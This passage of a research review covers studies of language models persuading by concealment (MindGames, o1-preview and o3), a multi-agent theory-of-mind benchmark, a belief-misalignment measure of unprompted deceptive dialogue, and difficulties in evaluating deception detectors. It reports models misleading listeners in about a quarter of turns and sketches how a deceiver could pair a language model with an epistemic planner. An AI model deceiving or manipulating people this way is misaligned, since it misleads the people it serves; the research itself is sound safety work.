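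Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target favours C. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. If it learns that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it also learns that B speeds up development and increases trust, it chooses B. Every game follows this pattern, so telling the target everything fails. A successful persuader gives the target no false belief about any of the nine facts. By the stricter definitions this is concealment rather than deception, although the target may wrongly conclude that A suits it best.

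The target is a simple program that believes whatever it hears, picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, and reveals what it knows and wants only when asked. In half the games, the persuader can see this information from the start, as Christian's Deception Planner can. A program would then have only 2⁴ = 16 sets of facts to check, because the target lacks four facts. In the other games, the persuader has to ask the target for the information.

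o1-preview persuaded the target in 78 per cent of games when it could see what the target knew and wanted. When it could not, its success rate was not significantly higher than the 10 per cent that Moore and colleagues allowed for chance. The 124 human participants succeeded in 22 per cent of games when they could see this information and 29 per cent when they could not. Their low scores may be due more to the instructions and the amount of information to keep track of than to any difficulty understanding the target.

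o1-preview failed mainly because it did not ask. It revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, and none of the models did so in more than 23 per cent. A hint that questions might help did not improve the results. But when Moore and colleagues replaced free conversation with an explicit choice between revealing a fact and asking a question, o1-preview succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 games. It could use the answers once it had them. An epistemic planner would have the questions in its list of actions from the start, as sensing actions.

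Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's later model o3 in a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, and also replaced the simple program with human targets. Some targets played a role with assigned preferences, and others used their own. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | People, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind visible | o3, target's mind visible |
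|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences. The 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games. The researchers excluded about 65 per cent of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their preferences.

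o3 did not succeed by working out what its human targets needed to learn. Moore and colleagues calculated what the simple program would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the games with assigned preferences and a hidden target, o3 would have persuaded it 2 per cent of the time instead of 51. The human persuaders would also have managed only 2 per cent. People were easier targets partly because they volunteered information. When two proposals seemed equally good, they could also give way to the persuader, whereas the program kept its first choice. And in some games the persuader's proposal was good for the target as well, so persuading it did no harm.

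These results also expose a weakness in the symbolic planners, which assume that a target changes its plan only when its beliefs change. Real people also respond to being asked, to repetition and to the amount of argument. A deceiver could therefore mispredict what people will do even with a perfect model of their beliefs, and could still get its way with a poor one.

### Acting on what teammates know

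*EnactToM* tests teams of two to four agents in a simulated household, where each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. A goal might be for a bowl to be on a table and for one agent to know that another knows it is there. No goal requires a false belief, but the benchmark is relevant to planned deception because it uses a symbolic planner to check the problems given to language models.

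A language model writes each task, and a compiler translates the knowledge goals into ordinary atoms and adds actions for observing and informing. Each message an agent may send is also an atom, and the inform action deletes it, so a plan cannot use more messages than the task allows. If a classical planner finds a plan, the goal is logically reachable. A further check gives a team of language models all the private information and drops the task if they fail. Without this check, 51 per cent of generated tasks were physically impossible even for a fully informed team.

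A task counts as solved when its physical goals are met at the end. The agents then answer questions about what their teammates know. On the hard half of the benchmark, seven models answered an average of 45 per cent of these questions correctly but solved between 3 and 8 per cent of the tasks. No model solved any task in all three of its attempts.

*EnactToM* concludes that models can report what others know but cannot reliably act on it. Results on the easier half of its tasks do not clearly support this. Gemini Flash solved 43 per cent of those tasks but answered only 28 per cent of the questions about what others know, and GPT-5.4 scored 18 per cent on both. The task generator built the hard half mostly from examples that models had failed to solve, and this selection may have created much of the gap between answering questions and solving tasks. The published percentages are also consistent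 with about 40 tasks in each half, not the 150 that the paper describes.

In one transcript, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but told nobody until a teammate had guessed and put it in the wrong one. Some agents had private goals, and a few of these conflicted with the team's. One agent needed a fridge closed at the end, while the team needed it open, and it announced its plan to close the fridge before it did. In another task, two agents revealed their conflicting goals in their first messages. An agent trying to deceive its teammates would have kept quiet. These are isolated examples, so they don't show how often agents are this open.

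### Deceiving when nobody asks for it

A model that can create a false belief when asked may never do so unprompted. To measure a model's tendency to deceive, researchers have to leave deception out of the instructions and then recognise it when it occurs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this by scoring the effect on a listener, which doesn't require knowing what the speaker intended.

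Their model of the listener assigns a probability to each of k facts. A statement can affirm a fact, deny it or leave it out, and the listener assumes that anything stated is correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. The score, called belief misalignment, is

( ‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖ ) / n.

Here φ lists the facts' true values, 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's probabilities for these facts are b₀ before the conversation and bₙ after the speaker's n turns, and ‖ ‖ adds up the errors over all the facts. In practice, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

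Suppose the letter is in the kitchen, and Bob assigns a probability of 0.5 to it being in the study. Ann truthfully says it was in the study when he went out, and his probability rises to 0.8. His error has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, so the score is 0.3, while a count of false statements would be zero. The measure can therefore detect paltering if the estimate of Bob's beliefs is right. Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues. The ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with the number of falsehoods.

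Eight language models played a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker and a negotiator. Their default instructions gave them a goal, such as getting a buyer to view the house, but did not mention deception. Abdulhai and colleagues report deception in about 26 per cent of turns, and an increase of up to 31 per cent when they told the models to deceive. The 26 per cent matches the average of another measure, in which a language model judges whether each turn is deceptive.

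On the study's own measure, the default average was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, a negative score means that the listener became better informed. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 stands for no change, and 0.41 would mean that listeners ended up slightly closer to the truth. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't show how current models behave.

The belief misalignment score can also be used to train models. In the house-selling task, a model trained to keep misalignment low scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Another version, trained on a filtered set of dialogues, had a misalignment score of 0.25 and a task reward of 0.52, so much of the reduction in misalignment may be possible with almost no loss of task reward.

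### What a language model believes and wants

A score based on the listener cannot show whether the speaker meant to mislead. A symbolic planner's goal and beliefs are written in the problem description. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why a language model's goals and beliefs are hard to establish. They want examples of strategic deception that researchers can label with confidence, to test programs meant to detect it.

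One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. The same reasoning applied to Ann's planner, which dropped send-out when Bob was asleep. For the planner, this test changes only one part of the problem.

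Changing a language model's prompt may have effects the researcher didn't intend, such as making the model treat the new situation as fiction. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a guard who has to tell the president whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it wrote the scene like a story, describing the guard's posture and steady voice. With prompts from this test, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it stop. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a model is trying to deceive anyone.

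The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different language model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think Gemini was probably mistaken about its identity rather than lying about it. If so, a researcher would be wrong to label its answers as lies because it gives its real name in other conversations.

Smith and colleagues describe the general problem as a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two allows a reasonable guess at the third. An observer of animals can usually assume that they want food, safety or a mate, and infer their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. In a conversation, its statements are its only actions, so there is nothing else to compare them with. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that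 act as agents may give clearer evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes a plan to mislead someone, it is strong evidence that the model planned to deceive. But the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the model did not plan to deceive.

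The experiment by Slater and colleagues avoids part of this problem. The prompt states the goal, and a program calculates what each character believes, so GPT-5 clearly produced the false beliefs it was told to produce. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5 reasoned about the characters' minds or relied on familiar patterns in the text. Nor does it show that GPT-5 would ever aim to mislead Olivia unless told to.

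### Adding explicit belief tracking

Some researchers give language models a symbolic method for working out beliefs. Melanie Sclar and colleagues built an add-on for existing models that tracks the beliefs of several characters. DEL-ToM, from 2025, applies dynamic epistemic logic while a model works on its answer, and *Mind the Perspective* (2026) has the model reason recursively about perspectives. Other work resembles goal recognition. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning, which infers an agent's beliefs and goals by finding ones that would make its actions sensible. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) builds a model of a rational agent for each new situation. These projects address understanding other agents,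 which is only part of planning to change their beliefs.

Some of the tests above already divide the work in this way. In MindGames, a language model sorts each message into facts revealed and questions asked, and a fixed rule then decides what the target chooses. A deceiver could similarly use a language model to turn a description of the house into atoms, actions and rules about who sees what, and an epistemic planner to find the plan. This would create a record of the target's supposed beliefs and the deceiver's goal, so anyone could check whether the goal included a false belief. The plan could still fail if the language model was wrong about what Bob can see.
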